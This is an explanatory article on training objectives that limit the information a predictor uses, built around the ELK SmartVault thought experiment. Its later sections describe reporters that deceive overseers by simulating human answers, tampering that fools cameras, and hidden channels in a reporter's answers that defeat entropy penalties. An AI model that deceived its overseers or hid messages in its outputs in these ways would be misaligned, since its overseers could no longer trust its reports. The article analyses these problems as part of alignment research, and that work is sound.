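# Training predictors that do not exploit hidden variables: objectives that limit information

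## Predictors, hidden causes and latent inputs

A predictor is a model that receives an input and assigns probabilities to the possible values of a target. A weather model receives today's measurements and gives a probability of rain tomorrow. A language model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Engineers train such models on many recorded pairs of input and target. A training program runs the model on the inputs and scores the probability that the model gave to each recorded target. It then uses gradient descent to change the model's parameters in small steps that improve the score.

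A predictor's score depends only on the probabilities it assigns, not on how it arrived at them. Records have causes that they leave out. Medical charts, for example, reflect what doctors noticed in their patients' faces, though nobody wrote it down. An unrecorded cause like this is called a hidden variable (or latent variable). A predictor that infers a hidden variable from its traces in the input will score better than one that does not, whether or not its designers wanted it to make that inference. Some researchers have therefore proposed training objectives that limit the information a predictor can use. Those objectives have to work against the ordinary one, which has an exact mathematical description.

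### Log loss and the measures of information

The usual score is log loss. If a predictor gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.152 bits for 0.9, 3.322 bits for 0.1, and infinite for 0. Training lowers the average loss over the records.

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse expected score. The idea came from meteorology, where Brier in 1950 sought a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*,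 extends this to predictors with inputs. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss reaches its minimum only if the model gives the true conditional distribution of the target for almost every input. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so a model at the minimum would reproduce the joint distribution of everything in its training data.

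How low the loss can go depends on a few quantities from information theory, and a small example shows all of them. Each night, a vault holds a diamond with probability 1/2. The target is whether the diamond is there tonight. The input is one glimpse from a poor camera, which shows the true state 90% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, whether or not the diamond is there.

Entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities of the target and has no input:

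H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For the diamond it is 1 bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can have. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the input is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x)

After the glimpse, the best predictor gives 90% to whatever the camera showed. It loses 0.152 bits on nine nights out of ten and 3.322 bits on the tenth, an average of 0.469 bits. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information of input and target:

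I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here it is 0.531 bits, so a camera that is right nine times in ten conveys only about half of what there is to know. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives a similar example of a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1 in 100. Its rate is 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the channel carried pure noise, half of the symbols would still be correct by chance, but the rate would be zero.

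The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average extra loss of a predictor that uses the probabilities q when the true ones are p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An overconfident predictor that gives 99% to whatever the camera showed has an average loss of 0.677 bits, of which 0.469 are conditional entropy and 0.208 are divergence. A predictor that ignores the glimpse and always answers fifty-fifty has a loss of 1 bit, made up of the same 0.469 bits of conditional entropy and a divergence of 0.531 bits, which equals the mutual information it did not use.

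In general, expected log loss is the conditional entropy of the target plus the average divergence of the predictor from the true distribution (Waghmare and Ziegel give the corresponding decomposition for every proper scoring rule). Once the designers have fixed the input, training can change only the divergence. Any regularity in the data that the predictor has missed adds to the divergence, so learning it always lowers the expected loss, whatever its source.

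### Why hidden variables come with the data

Suppose now that nobody ever opens the vault. The records hold two glimpses from each night, and the camera's errors on the two occasions are independent. The diamond appears nowhere in the data. A predictor of the second glimpse that ignored the first would lose 1 bit a night. But the first glimpse is evidence about the diamond, and the diamond affects the second glimpse. If the first shows a diamond, the second will show one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a predictor that gives this figure has an average loss of 0.680 bits. The saving of 0.32 bits runs entirely through a variable that no one recorded. In symbols, with h for the hidden variable,

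p(y|x) = Σ p(h|x) p(y|h)

whenever the input x bears on the target y only through h. The left side is what log loss trains the predictor to output, and the right side contains an inference about the hidden variable.

A table of frequencies would produce the same 82%, so the predictor need not contain anything recognisable as a belief about a diamond. With longer histories the table becomes unwieldy, because twenty glimpses can come in more than a million different sequences. Yet the best forecast of the next glimpse depends only on how many more glimpses showed the diamond than showed an empty pedestal, and that running difference amounts to an estimate of the hidden state. For rich data, this kind of inference is likely to be an easier way to reach a low loss than a table, though this is an expectation about learned models and not a consequence of the theorem. In his talk *Eliciting latent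 knowledge*, Paul Christiano gives the example of a video model, which may infer the positions and velocities of objects because predicting the next frame requires them.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the same picture to language models. The "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text, from what people write on the internet to how engineers scrape and filter it. The date on which someone collected a passage is then another hidden variable for the model to estimate. Modelling more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so they expect a trained model to represent the immediate surroundings of a text's author in some detail and remote events only coarsely. Real training also stops well short of the theoretical minimum because data and model size are finite, so the theorem shows the direction in which training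 pushes but rather little about how far a given model has gone.

### The guarded diamond

The diamond comes from a thought experiment that much of the later work uses as a test case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. Its predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would approve.

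This setup is vulnerable because people judge the footage. An action sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, produces footage that looks just as good as footage from a sequence that keeps the diamond safe. Yet if the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the theft, its calculations must somehow take the tampering into account, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

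Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has inferred and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator takes only the actions and the observed and predicted footage from the predictor, and gives the answer a person would reach from them. The two agree on cases that people understand. When the human labels contain a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because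 it copies the mistake.

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers where people cannot see what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of the proposals submitted to the organisation's contest on the problem, compares two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone and the camera has been hacked. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. The human simulator's answer is a function of the footage and the actions, so it carries zero bits about the diamond for anyone who already has those. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more would not necessarily fix this, because a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick,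 roughly at random, a story that fits the footage. Its answers would have high entropy but still no mutual information with what happened in the vault, given the footage.

The direct translator, which reports honestly, may be more complex than the human simulator. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, which has a fixed size, whereas the direct translator has to bridge the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours. Christiano and colleagues point out that this gap could grow with no obvious limit as predictors become larger and stranger. They count a training method as defeated once they can describe a single coherent case in which it fails. The case they mostly use is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They concede that no real model will be so orderly, but argue that if a method fails in the orderly case, we can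 hardly count on the disorder of real models to make it work. That argument is reasonable if one wants a guarantee, but it leaves open how often the failure would occur in models that people actually train.

### How predictors exploit what is hidden

In the SmartVault, the predictor's inferences are useful but hard to extract. In other designs, the inference itself defeats the design's purpose, which can happen in three ways that need different remedies.

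A predictor may infer the hidden state from context. In the bottleneck design that Krakovna, Varma and Kumar propose in *ELK contest submission*, the predictor is meant to learn about the diamond only from a reporter's answers. But if the rest of the footage reveals where the diamond is, the predictor doesn't need the reporter. Forbidding this inference outright is hard because the predictor also needs background knowledge, meaning what it is allowed to know before it sees the case at hand. In the small example, the camera's 90% reliability is background knowledge, and the conclusion that the diamond is probably there tonight is an inference about the case. Log loss rewards both through the same average. Most of the proposals depend on whether a training objective can separate them.

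Information leaks differently through a latent input, which is an extra value that the predictor receives beside the observed one. It can be random noise or a code that describes a hidden variable. During training, the code often comes from a second network, an encoder, which receives the target as input. Suppose the encoder supplies one bit, which it sets to 1 exactly when the diamond is there. The predictor's loss falls from 0.469 bits to zero, and it no longer needs the glimpse. On a night when the answer is still unknown, no encoder can compute the bit. If the designers replace it with a coin toss, the predictor will always assign probability 1 to its answer, but that answer will be wrong half the time.

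An appendix to the report by Christiano and colleagues builds the SmartVault's predictor with such a code. One network gives probabilities for the code before the outcome is known, and a second gives probabilities after seeing the outcome. The training loss includes the KL divergence between the two, so the loss is higher when seeing the outcome changes the probabilities more. It matters which probabilities the code is drawn from, and the appendix's text and pseudocode differ on this. The text names the standard variational bound, in which the network that reconstructs the footage uses a code drawn from the second network's probabilities. The pseudocode draws the code from the first network's probabilities instead, so the code cannot reveal the outcome.

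In the remaining case, the predictor may describe its data perfectly and still mislead its users, because the records reflect luck or a cause that will be absent when the predictor is used. For example, guards might leave the vault unlocked only on nights when a trusted informant has told them that no thief is about. The records omit the informant, so in the data an unlocked vault goes with a safe diamond, and a predictor that learns this pattern describes the data correctly. But a system that relies on the predictor and unlocks the vault without an informant will lose the diamond. Luck has a similar effect when someone selects records by their outcome. If the data include only nights on which the diamond survived, leaving the door open will appear safe even if the diamond survived by luck.

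Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inference behind this with buried treasure. If we learn that someone will find treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure was very probably there yesterday. This is a sound conclusion about the past. But it is a mistake to ask a predictor for a course of action that ends in finding treasure and then dig where it describes someone digging, because asking the question does not put treasure there. More training on the same records would not help, because the predictor's divergence from them is already zero.

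There is also an opposite failure, known as posterior collapse, in which the trained model ignores its latent input altogether.

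## What a latent input is worth to a predictor and what it costs

A latent input can lower a predictor's loss only by providing information that the observed input lacks. Many training objectives also penalize the use of that information. Whether a trained model relies on its latent input depends largely on how the reduction in loss compares with the penalty. We can calculate both exactly for the vault.

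### The most that a latent input can save

Write X for the observed input, Y for the target and Z for the latent input. The best predictor without Z has an expected loss of H(Y|X), and the best predictor with Z has an expected loss of H(Y|X,Z). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

*On Experiments* (2025) gives a short derivation for the case without X. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) starts from the requirement that processing extra information cannot make it more useful for prediction. Up to a constant factor, (conditional) mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, and it is the measure that log loss yields.

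Suppose Z reports exactly whether the diamond is there. The report saves 1 bit a night for a predictor that cannot read the camera. For one that can, it saves only the remaining 0.469 bits if the camera's cues are 90% reliable, and 0.081 bits if they are 99% reliable. The report can therefore lose most of its value during a single training run, as the predictor learns to read its input.

Giving a predictor random noise does not reduce its loss if the noise is independent of the glimpse and the diamond jointly. Independence from the diamond alone is not enough. Suppose Z records only whether the camera erred tonight. Errors are equally common with and without a diamond, so Z by itself carries zero bits about the diamond. But a predictor that also has the glimpse can reverse the glimpse on nights when the camera erred, which reduces its loss from 0.469 bits to zero.

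### Distortion and rate

Write q(z|x,y) for the encoder that supplies Z during training, and m(z|x) for the prior, the distribution that supplies Z in use. The prior may or may not depend on the input. The probability that the whole system then gives to y is the sum of m(z|x) p(y|x,z) over all possible codes. For large codes this sum is too long to compute, so variational autoencoders, which train an encoder and a decoder together, minimise an upper bound on the loss instead. (The decoder is the part that predicts from the code.)

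The bound follows from Bayes' rule:

p(z|x,y) = m(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)

Take logarithms, average over codes from the encoder, and rearrange. Writing KL for the divergence, this gives

D + R = −log₂ p(y|x) + KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y))

where D, the distortion, is the average of −log₂ p(y|x,z), and R, the rate, is KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ m(z|x)). The last divergence is never negative, so D + R is at least as large as the true loss. The distortion is the predictor's loss when it has the encoder's code. The rate is the number of extra bits that it takes to transmit that code with a scheme designed for the prior.

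Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that these two quantities bracket the information in the code. Their model has no observed input, but the same argument with one gives, on average over the data,

H(Y|X) − D ≤ I(Y;Z|X) ≤ R

So D + R can never fall below H(Y|X). A predictor that ignores Z and knows the true conditional probabilities reaches this minimum, with D = H(Y|X) and R = 0. A predictor that uses Z can at best match it. Alemi and colleagues conclude that, for sufficiently flexible models, the standard objective cannot distinguish a model that puts everything into its code from one that puts nothing there. A latent input improves the total only for a predictor that cannot reach the minimum without it.

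### The bits-back argument

The sum D + R is also the length of a message. If we ignore the observed input, a sender can transmit the target to a receiver who has the same model in two steps. The sender draws a code z from the encoder and transmits it using −log₂ m(z) bits, then transmits the target using another −log₂ p(y|z) bits.

This procedure is wasteful if several codes would serve equally well. Suppose the code has two binary digits. The first indicates whether the diamond is there, and the second is random. Sending both takes 2 bits under a uniform prior, but the sender can use the second digit to carry a bit of another message that has to be sent anyway. Once the receiver has decoded the target, they can run the encoder, see that the second digit was random, and read the other message's bit from it. The code therefore takes only 1 bit net. In general, the receiver gets back −log₂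 q(z|y) bits, which is why the method is called "bits-back coding", and the expected net length is exactly D + R.

Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019) turned this scheme into a working compressor in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The compressed files took 0.19 bits per pixel for black-and-white versions of the images, which matches D + R to two decimal places. The greyscale originals took 1.41 bits per pixel, compared with a theoretical 1.39.

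Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, used the argument to explain posterior collapse. Researchers had commonly blamed the training process: early codes carry little information, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the encoder copy the prior, which brings the rate to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that a strong decoder should ignore its code even if training worked perfectly. The expected message length is at least

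H(data) + KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z|y))

The second term is zero only if the encoder outputs exactly the distribution of codes given by Bayes' rule. Practical encoders output simple distributions, which almost never match it. If the decoder models the data without using the code, the correct distribution is just the prior, which an encoder can easily match, so the term can be zero. As a result, the code leaves out whatever the decoder can predict without it.

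This gives designers some control over what the code contains. Chen and colleagues suggest a decoder that takes only a small window of neighbouring pixels as input. The window is enough to model texture but not overall shape, so the code has to carry the shape. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argues that this makes the decoder much weaker, and proposes a design in which using the code is always better in theory, however strong the decoder is.

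### The costs in the vault

In the vault, the encoder can be exact, so the extra term in the bits-back argument is zero and the result depends on the prior. If the prior is fixed at 50/50, an exact report has a rate of 1 bit and reduces the distortion from 0.469 bits to zero. The added rate exceeds the reduction in distortion, so training favours a predictor that ignores Z.

The excess rate is 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information of the report and the glimpse, because the rate counts information that the camera had already supplied. There are two ways to remove this excess. One is to let the prior depend on the glimpse, so that it gives 90% to whatever the camera showed. The rate of the exact report then falls to 0.469 bits, and using Z ties with ignoring it. The other is to change the code so that Z encodes only whether the camera erred. A fixed prior of 10/90 is then accurate, and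 the rate is again 0.469 bits.

When the two options tie, small errors in the networks decide between them. If the prior were overconfident in the camera and gave 99% to what it showed, the rate would be 0.677 bits and ignoring Z would be better. If the predictor were overconfident and the prior were not, using Z would be better. In effect, whichever network has learned to interpret the glimpse better ends up interpreting it.

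| Training objective | Loss with an exact report | Loss if the predictor ignores Z | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| D + R, prior fixed at 50/50 | 1 | 0.469 | ignoring Z |
| D + R, prior follows the glimpse | 0.469 | 0.469 | neither |
| D + R/4, prior fixed at 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.469 | using Z |
| D + R with the first bit free, prior fixed at 50/50 | 0 | 0.469 | using Z |

The last row shows how a remedy for collapse can produce leakage. With 1 bit free, the predictor can reach zero loss by copying its answer from Z, so training does not push it to use the glimpse. When Z is then drawn by coin toss, its accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% for a predictor trained without a latent input. If Z were drawn from a prior conditioned on the glimpse, a single draw would be right 82% of the time, and averaging over many draws would restore the correct probabilities. But the free bit also removes the pressure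 to learn such a prior, because the whole rate under the 50/50 prior is already exempt from the penalty.

### A price, an allowance or a conditional charge

The information bottleneck puts a price on every bit. In its original form it compresses the observed input into a variable M, from which the predictor has to work. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, write the loss as

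β I(X;M) − I(Y;M)

where the designers choose β. They give the example of a remote weather station that must send its measurements over a poor connection to a server that makes the forecast. M cannot tell the server more about tomorrow's weather than it tells about the measurements, so at any price above 1 the best M is pure noise. In the vault, transmission stops paying sooner. The full glimpse costs β bits and is worth 0.531. At slightly higher prices a noisy copy of the glimpse still pays, but above a price of 0.64 no copy does.

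For a latent input, the corresponding loss is D + βR, where β tends to work as a switch. If the prior follows the glimpse, making full use of the exact report is optimal for any β below 1, and ignoring it is optimal for any β above 1, so no value of β selects a partial report. Alemi and colleagues point out more generally that β cannot single out a trade-off wherever distortion and rate exchange at a constant ratio. The penalty also doesn't depend on what the bits are about. As β rises, the information that survives is whatever predicts the target best per bit, which may well be the hidden variable that the designers wanted to keep out.

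A bottleneck partly separates background knowledge from information about the current case. The camera's 90% reliability is stored in the predictor's parameters and uses no bits, whereas tonight's glimpse has to pass through the bottleneck. But once it has, nothing in the objective stops the predictor from combining the glimpse with everything it has learned about vaults.

An allowance makes the first f bits free:

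D + max(R − f, 0)

Since D + R is at least H(Y|X), the minimum of this loss is H(Y|X) − f, or zero if f is larger than H(Y|X). An allowance of f bits therefore permits up to f bits of leakage, and the diamond needs only one. Alemi and colleagues use a related loss, D + |σ − R|, which penalises departures from a target rate σ in both directions. In a small synthetic test, it brought the rate to 0.4999 nats for a target of 0.5, while the standard objective left it at 0.0002. (A nat is 1.443 bits.) *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) cautions that such a penalty does not guarantee that the model will meet the target. Even if the model does, its code may carry less information than the rate indicates, since a prior that fits the codes badly also raises the rate. A physical limit, such as a channel with a single binary digit, does guarantee how much information can pass,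 but not what that information is about.

A conditional bottleneck charges only for what the observed input does not already give. Kalajdzievski, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Entropy Bottleneck*, designed one for predictors with two streams of data, because a network may follow the strong patterns within one stream and miss a small but crucial contribution from the other. With S for the second stream, in the notation used here, their loss is

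KL(q(z|s,x) ‖ m(z|x)) − β log p(y|x,z)

The first term is, on average, an upper bound on I(Z;S|X). Here β multiplies accuracy, so a larger β weakens the relative penalty on information. They tested the method on videos of rotating digits in which the digit changed at random half the time. The second stream gave the label of the next digit. By their calculation, the labels added 1.677 nats to what the video already showed. At a suitable β, the measured information in the code matched this figure on average, but for β between 0.1 and 0.2 the results varied widely from run to run.

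In that design the encoder never sees the target, so the code is equally available in training and in use. If an encoder does see the target, a conditional penalty removes the excess of 0.531 bits and the bias towards ignoring Z that came with it. This leaves the tie described above, which does not prevent leakage. The penalty also does not discourage the predictor from inferring hidden variables from X, because it does not apply to that inference.

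### Why information is hard to measure

The mutual information between an input and its code is harder to compute for images or text than for the vault, where we know every probability, because it depends on the overall distribution of codes, which is an average over all possible inputs. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that researchers had developed exact methods mainly for variables with a few discrete values and variables that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. In other cases, we have to use bounds. The rate is one bound that is quick to compute, but it is loose when the prior fits badly. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose another that compares every pair of examples in a batch. They expect it to be more accurate, but its computing time grows with the square of the batch size.

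Mutual information also assumes a perfect reader. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, point out that it equals the reduction in log loss for the best predictor imaginable, whereas a real predictor belongs to a limited family 𝒱, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. They therefore use a quantity called 𝒱-information, which another group had introduced:

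I_𝒱(Z→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest expected log loss of any predictor in 𝒱 that reads Z)

Suppose a code has two binary digits that are equal when the diamond is there and different when it is not, and each digit alone is as random as a coin toss. The code carries 1 bit about the diamond. A linear classifier gets nothing from it, because no weighted sum of the digits separates equal pairs from unequal ones. A small neural network can learn the rule and recover the whole bit. Recoding the pair as a single digit would not change the mutual information, but it would let the linear classifier use the bit too.

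Usable information is easier to estimate, since one can train a predictor from the family and measure its loss. Dubois and colleagues give error bounds that depend on the family's complexity. The estimate gives a lower bound on mutual information, while the rate is an upper bound. A rate of zero therefore means that no predictor can get information from the code, but if a trained predictor finds none, a better one still might.

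### Removing one named variable

The difference between the two bounds matters most when designers want to remove one particular variable, A, and keep everything else. The natural objective is the prediction loss plus λ times some measure of how strongly the representation depends on A. Adversarial training uses a second network as the measure. The adversary tries to predict A from the representation, and the encoder and predictor minimise

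(prediction loss) − λ × (adversary's loss)

so the encoder improves its score whenever it makes the adversary fail.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this removes the variable. They trained networks to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages, or whether a message mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. They used dialect as a proxy for race and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for race was right 49.0% of the time on the sentiment task, so the training appeared to have removed the variable completely.

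Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations. This attacker had the same architecture and training messages as the adversary, but it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training, and 63.1% on the mention task. Without an adversary, attackers had reached 64.5% on sentiment and 71.5% on mention, so the method had removed some of the information but not all of it.

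Stronger adversaries only partly helped. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on the sentiment task, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Attackers also beat chance on representations of the adversary's own training messages, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Elazar and Goldberg found that consistently recognised messages tended to contain rare words, and suggest that training had updated those words too few times to remove their association with one group. A more general explanation is that the encoder learns to defeat the current version of one particular adversary, which is a weaker condition than independence.

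Later work confirms that the problem extends beyond adversarial training. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used a range of nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the attribute from representations produced by several earlier methods, partly on the same Twitter data. In their two main comparisons, the classifiers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance against the best earlier method. Their own method penalises a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence, and it reduced the classifiers to about chance. It also lost some accuracy on the main task, especially when it had no task labels to identify what to preserve. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable language models, which suggests that part of it comes from how a model mixes the two kinds of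 information rather than from how they are related in the world.

Guarantees against every possible reader exist only under strong assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that removes a variable A perfectly if the representation takes finitely many values with known probabilities. Those probabilities are hard to estimate from few samples. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a new representation keeps everything except A if it is independent of A and a decoder can reconstruct the original exactly from the new representation and A together. Their proof assumes that the rest of the original's content is independent of A, and they concede that training on finite data may not achieve either the independence or the exact reconstruction.

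All of these methods need labels for A, and a hidden variable has none. In the vault, even perfect labels would not be enough. The code that records only whether the camera erred is independent of the diamond's state, so it would pass any test of independence, but combined with what the camera showed, it reveals that state. To block it, the penalty would have to make Z independent of the diamond's state given what the camera showed. That state is also the target here, so the condition is I(Y;Z|X) = 0, and a latent input that meets it cannot lower the loss.

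## A predictor that depends on a reporter's answers

Erasing a variable requires labels for it, and nobody can label what happened to the diamond in the cases that matter most. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) avoid the need for such labels in their contest entry *Route understanding through the human ontology*. (An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.) In their design, the predictor can't see the footage and can learn about the case only by asking a reporter questions in ordinary language. If the predictor can't do well without good answers, training should favour a reporter that gives them.

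### What each part receives and learns

The reporter turns the observations, which in the SmartVault would be the opening footage and the planned actions, into a function from questions to answers. The predictor receives only that function. It chooses questions and uses the answers to predict the later footage. The reporter is an encoder and the predictor is a decoder, and the code passed between them is the function instead of a list of numbers.

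Training adjusts both the predictor and the reporter to reduce the error in the predicted footage. Asking a question is an action, so the predictor learns which questions to ask by reinforcement learning. It tries different questions, and training makes it more likely to ask those that lead to a low loss. The reporter also trains on answers written by people, which should keep the interface in natural language. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also checking that a language model can answer questions about the observations well when given the interface as input.

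People can write answers only for cases they understand, so the footage loss has to push the reporter towards honesty in all other cases. After training, the designers would keep the reporter and question it about each action sequence they were considering.

### Why an honest reporter should win

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a human simulator discards more of what the system knows than a direct translator does. They assume that the direct translator keeps everything the system knows that human concepts can express. A predictor that relies on a human simulator should therefore have a higher loss than one that relies on a direct translator, if predicting some of the training videos well requires more than human understanding.

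A small example lets us calculate the size of this advantage. Suppose that in half of a set of hard cases, a screen with a picture of the diamond already stands in front of the camera. People cannot tell from the opening footage or the actions whether the screen is there, but the reporter can. In 80% of the cases with a screen, it later slips and reveals an empty pedestal. In all other cases, the camera keeps showing a diamond.

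If the reporter says truthfully whether there is a screen, the predictor's average loss is 0.361 bits. A human simulator would say "no screen" every time, so the predictor would have to rely on the overall frequency of an empty pedestal, which is 40%, and its average loss would be 0.971 bits. Honest answers therefore reduce the loss by an average of 0.610 bits per hard case.

That saving has to outweigh whatever the human simulator gains elsewhere. Suppose people mislabel 1% of questions, in ways that one could predict from what they saw. A direct translator that allows for a 1% error rate loses 0.081 bits per labelled question, while a human simulator loses nothing. With one labelled question per video and equal weights on the two losses, more than 13% of the videos would have to be hard cases for the direct translator to have the lower total loss. Christiano and colleagues propose a more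 forgiving way to score answers, which would reduce this disadvantage. A person compares each answer with an alternative and penalises it only if it is unambiguously worse. This removes the penalty for harmless differences from what a person would have written, but a true answer is still penalised when the person is confidently wrong.

A greater difficulty is that the saving depends on the screen slipping. If it never slips, the later footage is the same with or without a theft, so a truthful answer about the screen saves no bits. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the contest rules, asked entrants to handle this situation. After some kinds of tampering, no further action would reveal that anything was wrong, because a convincing simulation had replaced the real camera feed. The rules also allowed for undetectable tampering that, in human terms, is nothing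 like the detectable kind. A reporter that tells the truth only about screens that might slip would do just as well in training as one that always tells the truth. The design therefore depends on honesty generalising from tampering that is eventually revealed to tampering that never is.

### Questions that make honesty unnecessary

The submission includes a counterexample in which the reporter is a human simulator and the predictor queries it to recover the input. Anyone who has watched the opening footage can truthfully say whether a given spot was light or dark, and 4,096 such answers reproduce a black-and-white frame of 64 by 64 pixels. The predictor can then rebuild the observations and model the world itself.

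Krakovna and colleagues reply that one could penalise long or high-entropy answers. They would also train a second network to tell the model's questions and answers from human ones, as in generative adversarial networks, and penalise the model when the second network succeeds. A tight enough limit would stop the predictor from copying the entire input.

It would not stop the predictor from asking the reporter whether the pedestal will look empty later. This question is short and sounds human, and the reporter can answer it truthfully from its own model of the world. The predictor's loss is then 0.361 bits, the same as with a truthful answer about the screen. Also asking about the screen would not lower the loss further, so training no longer rewards the reporter for answering that question truthfully.

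The Alignment Research Center found a related weakness in proposals to reward reporters for helping a *person* predict the footage. A human simulator works out what the footage will show, then gives the answer a person would give after seeing it. Such answers help people more than true ones would, because they describe a world that behaves as people expect. Banning questions about the future would not prevent this. In the cases with a screen, the reporter could say that the diamond is on its pedestal and a thief is standing next to it, and the predictor would learn to expect an empty pedestal 80% of the time.

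| What the reporter's answers reflect | Predictor's loss if 80% of screens slip | Predictor's loss if no screen slips |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a screen | 0.361 | 0 |
| What a person would believe from the opening footage | 0.971 | 0 |
| What a person would believe given the reporter's forecast | 0.361 | 0 |

The argument for honesty compares only the top two rows. A human simulator that uses the reporter's own forecast imposes no penalty on the predictor, although it takes more computation than one that ignores the future.

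### Codes hidden in the answers

The reporter can also hide information in its answers, which is called steganography. If it has four ways of phrasing "yes", its choice among them can carry 2 bits that no human reader would notice. It can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions can carry 20 bits, which may be far more than the true answers would carry.

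The Alignment Research Center considered this problem for a family of entries that train a reporter to be useful to another AI. The most common version rewarded the reporter for helping a second model guess the predictor's internal activations, and others, like this one, used future observations. The family includes 16 winning individuals or teams, more than all the other families of winners combined. The organisers thought that simple hidden channels would essentially always be available, so they gave only an honourable mention to entries that those channels could defeat.

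The penalties in Krakovna and colleagues' prize-winning entry are a defence against the simple channels. When a reader asked how the penalties would work, Krakovna and colleagues answered that an entropy penalty discourages pointless variation, assuming that coded answers have higher entropy than true ones. They conceded that it does not deal with steganography in general.

That assumption can fail even in the screen example. Suppose the way the screen is fastened determines whether it will slip, and the reporter can infer this from the actions. The predictor may ask only one yes-or-no question about the present. A truthful answer about whether there is a screen has an entropy of 1 bit and leaves the predictor with a loss of 0.361 bits. If the reporter instead says "there is a screen" only when the screen is going to slip, the entropy falls to 0.971 bits and the loss falls to zero. The entropy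 penalty and the footage loss are therefore both lower for the false answer, even though it is worded like an ordinary one.

Other entrants proposed stronger defences. Some removed everything from the answers except their meaning, and some required answers to different questions to be consistent, so that a reporter could not invent each one separately. The organisers responded with a harder counterexample. Many possible worlds fit what a person has seen, and a reporter can describe one of them consistently while using its choice of world to send a message. It might, for example, encode the message in what it says is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering has taken place.

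The organisers regarded this as a substantial extra assumption, because finding a consistent world that encodes a given message may take too much computation. My example with one question avoids this problem only because it is so small.

The contest drew 197 proposals, and the organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A prize meant only that an entry had survived every counterexample published so far.

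### The price in accuracy

The submission's other counterexample concerns competitiveness. A predictor limited to a few short answers may be less accurate than one with access to everything, so developers might prefer the unrestricted one. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy could be small if a high-level summary in human terms, such as whether the diamond is in the room, is enough for good predictions.

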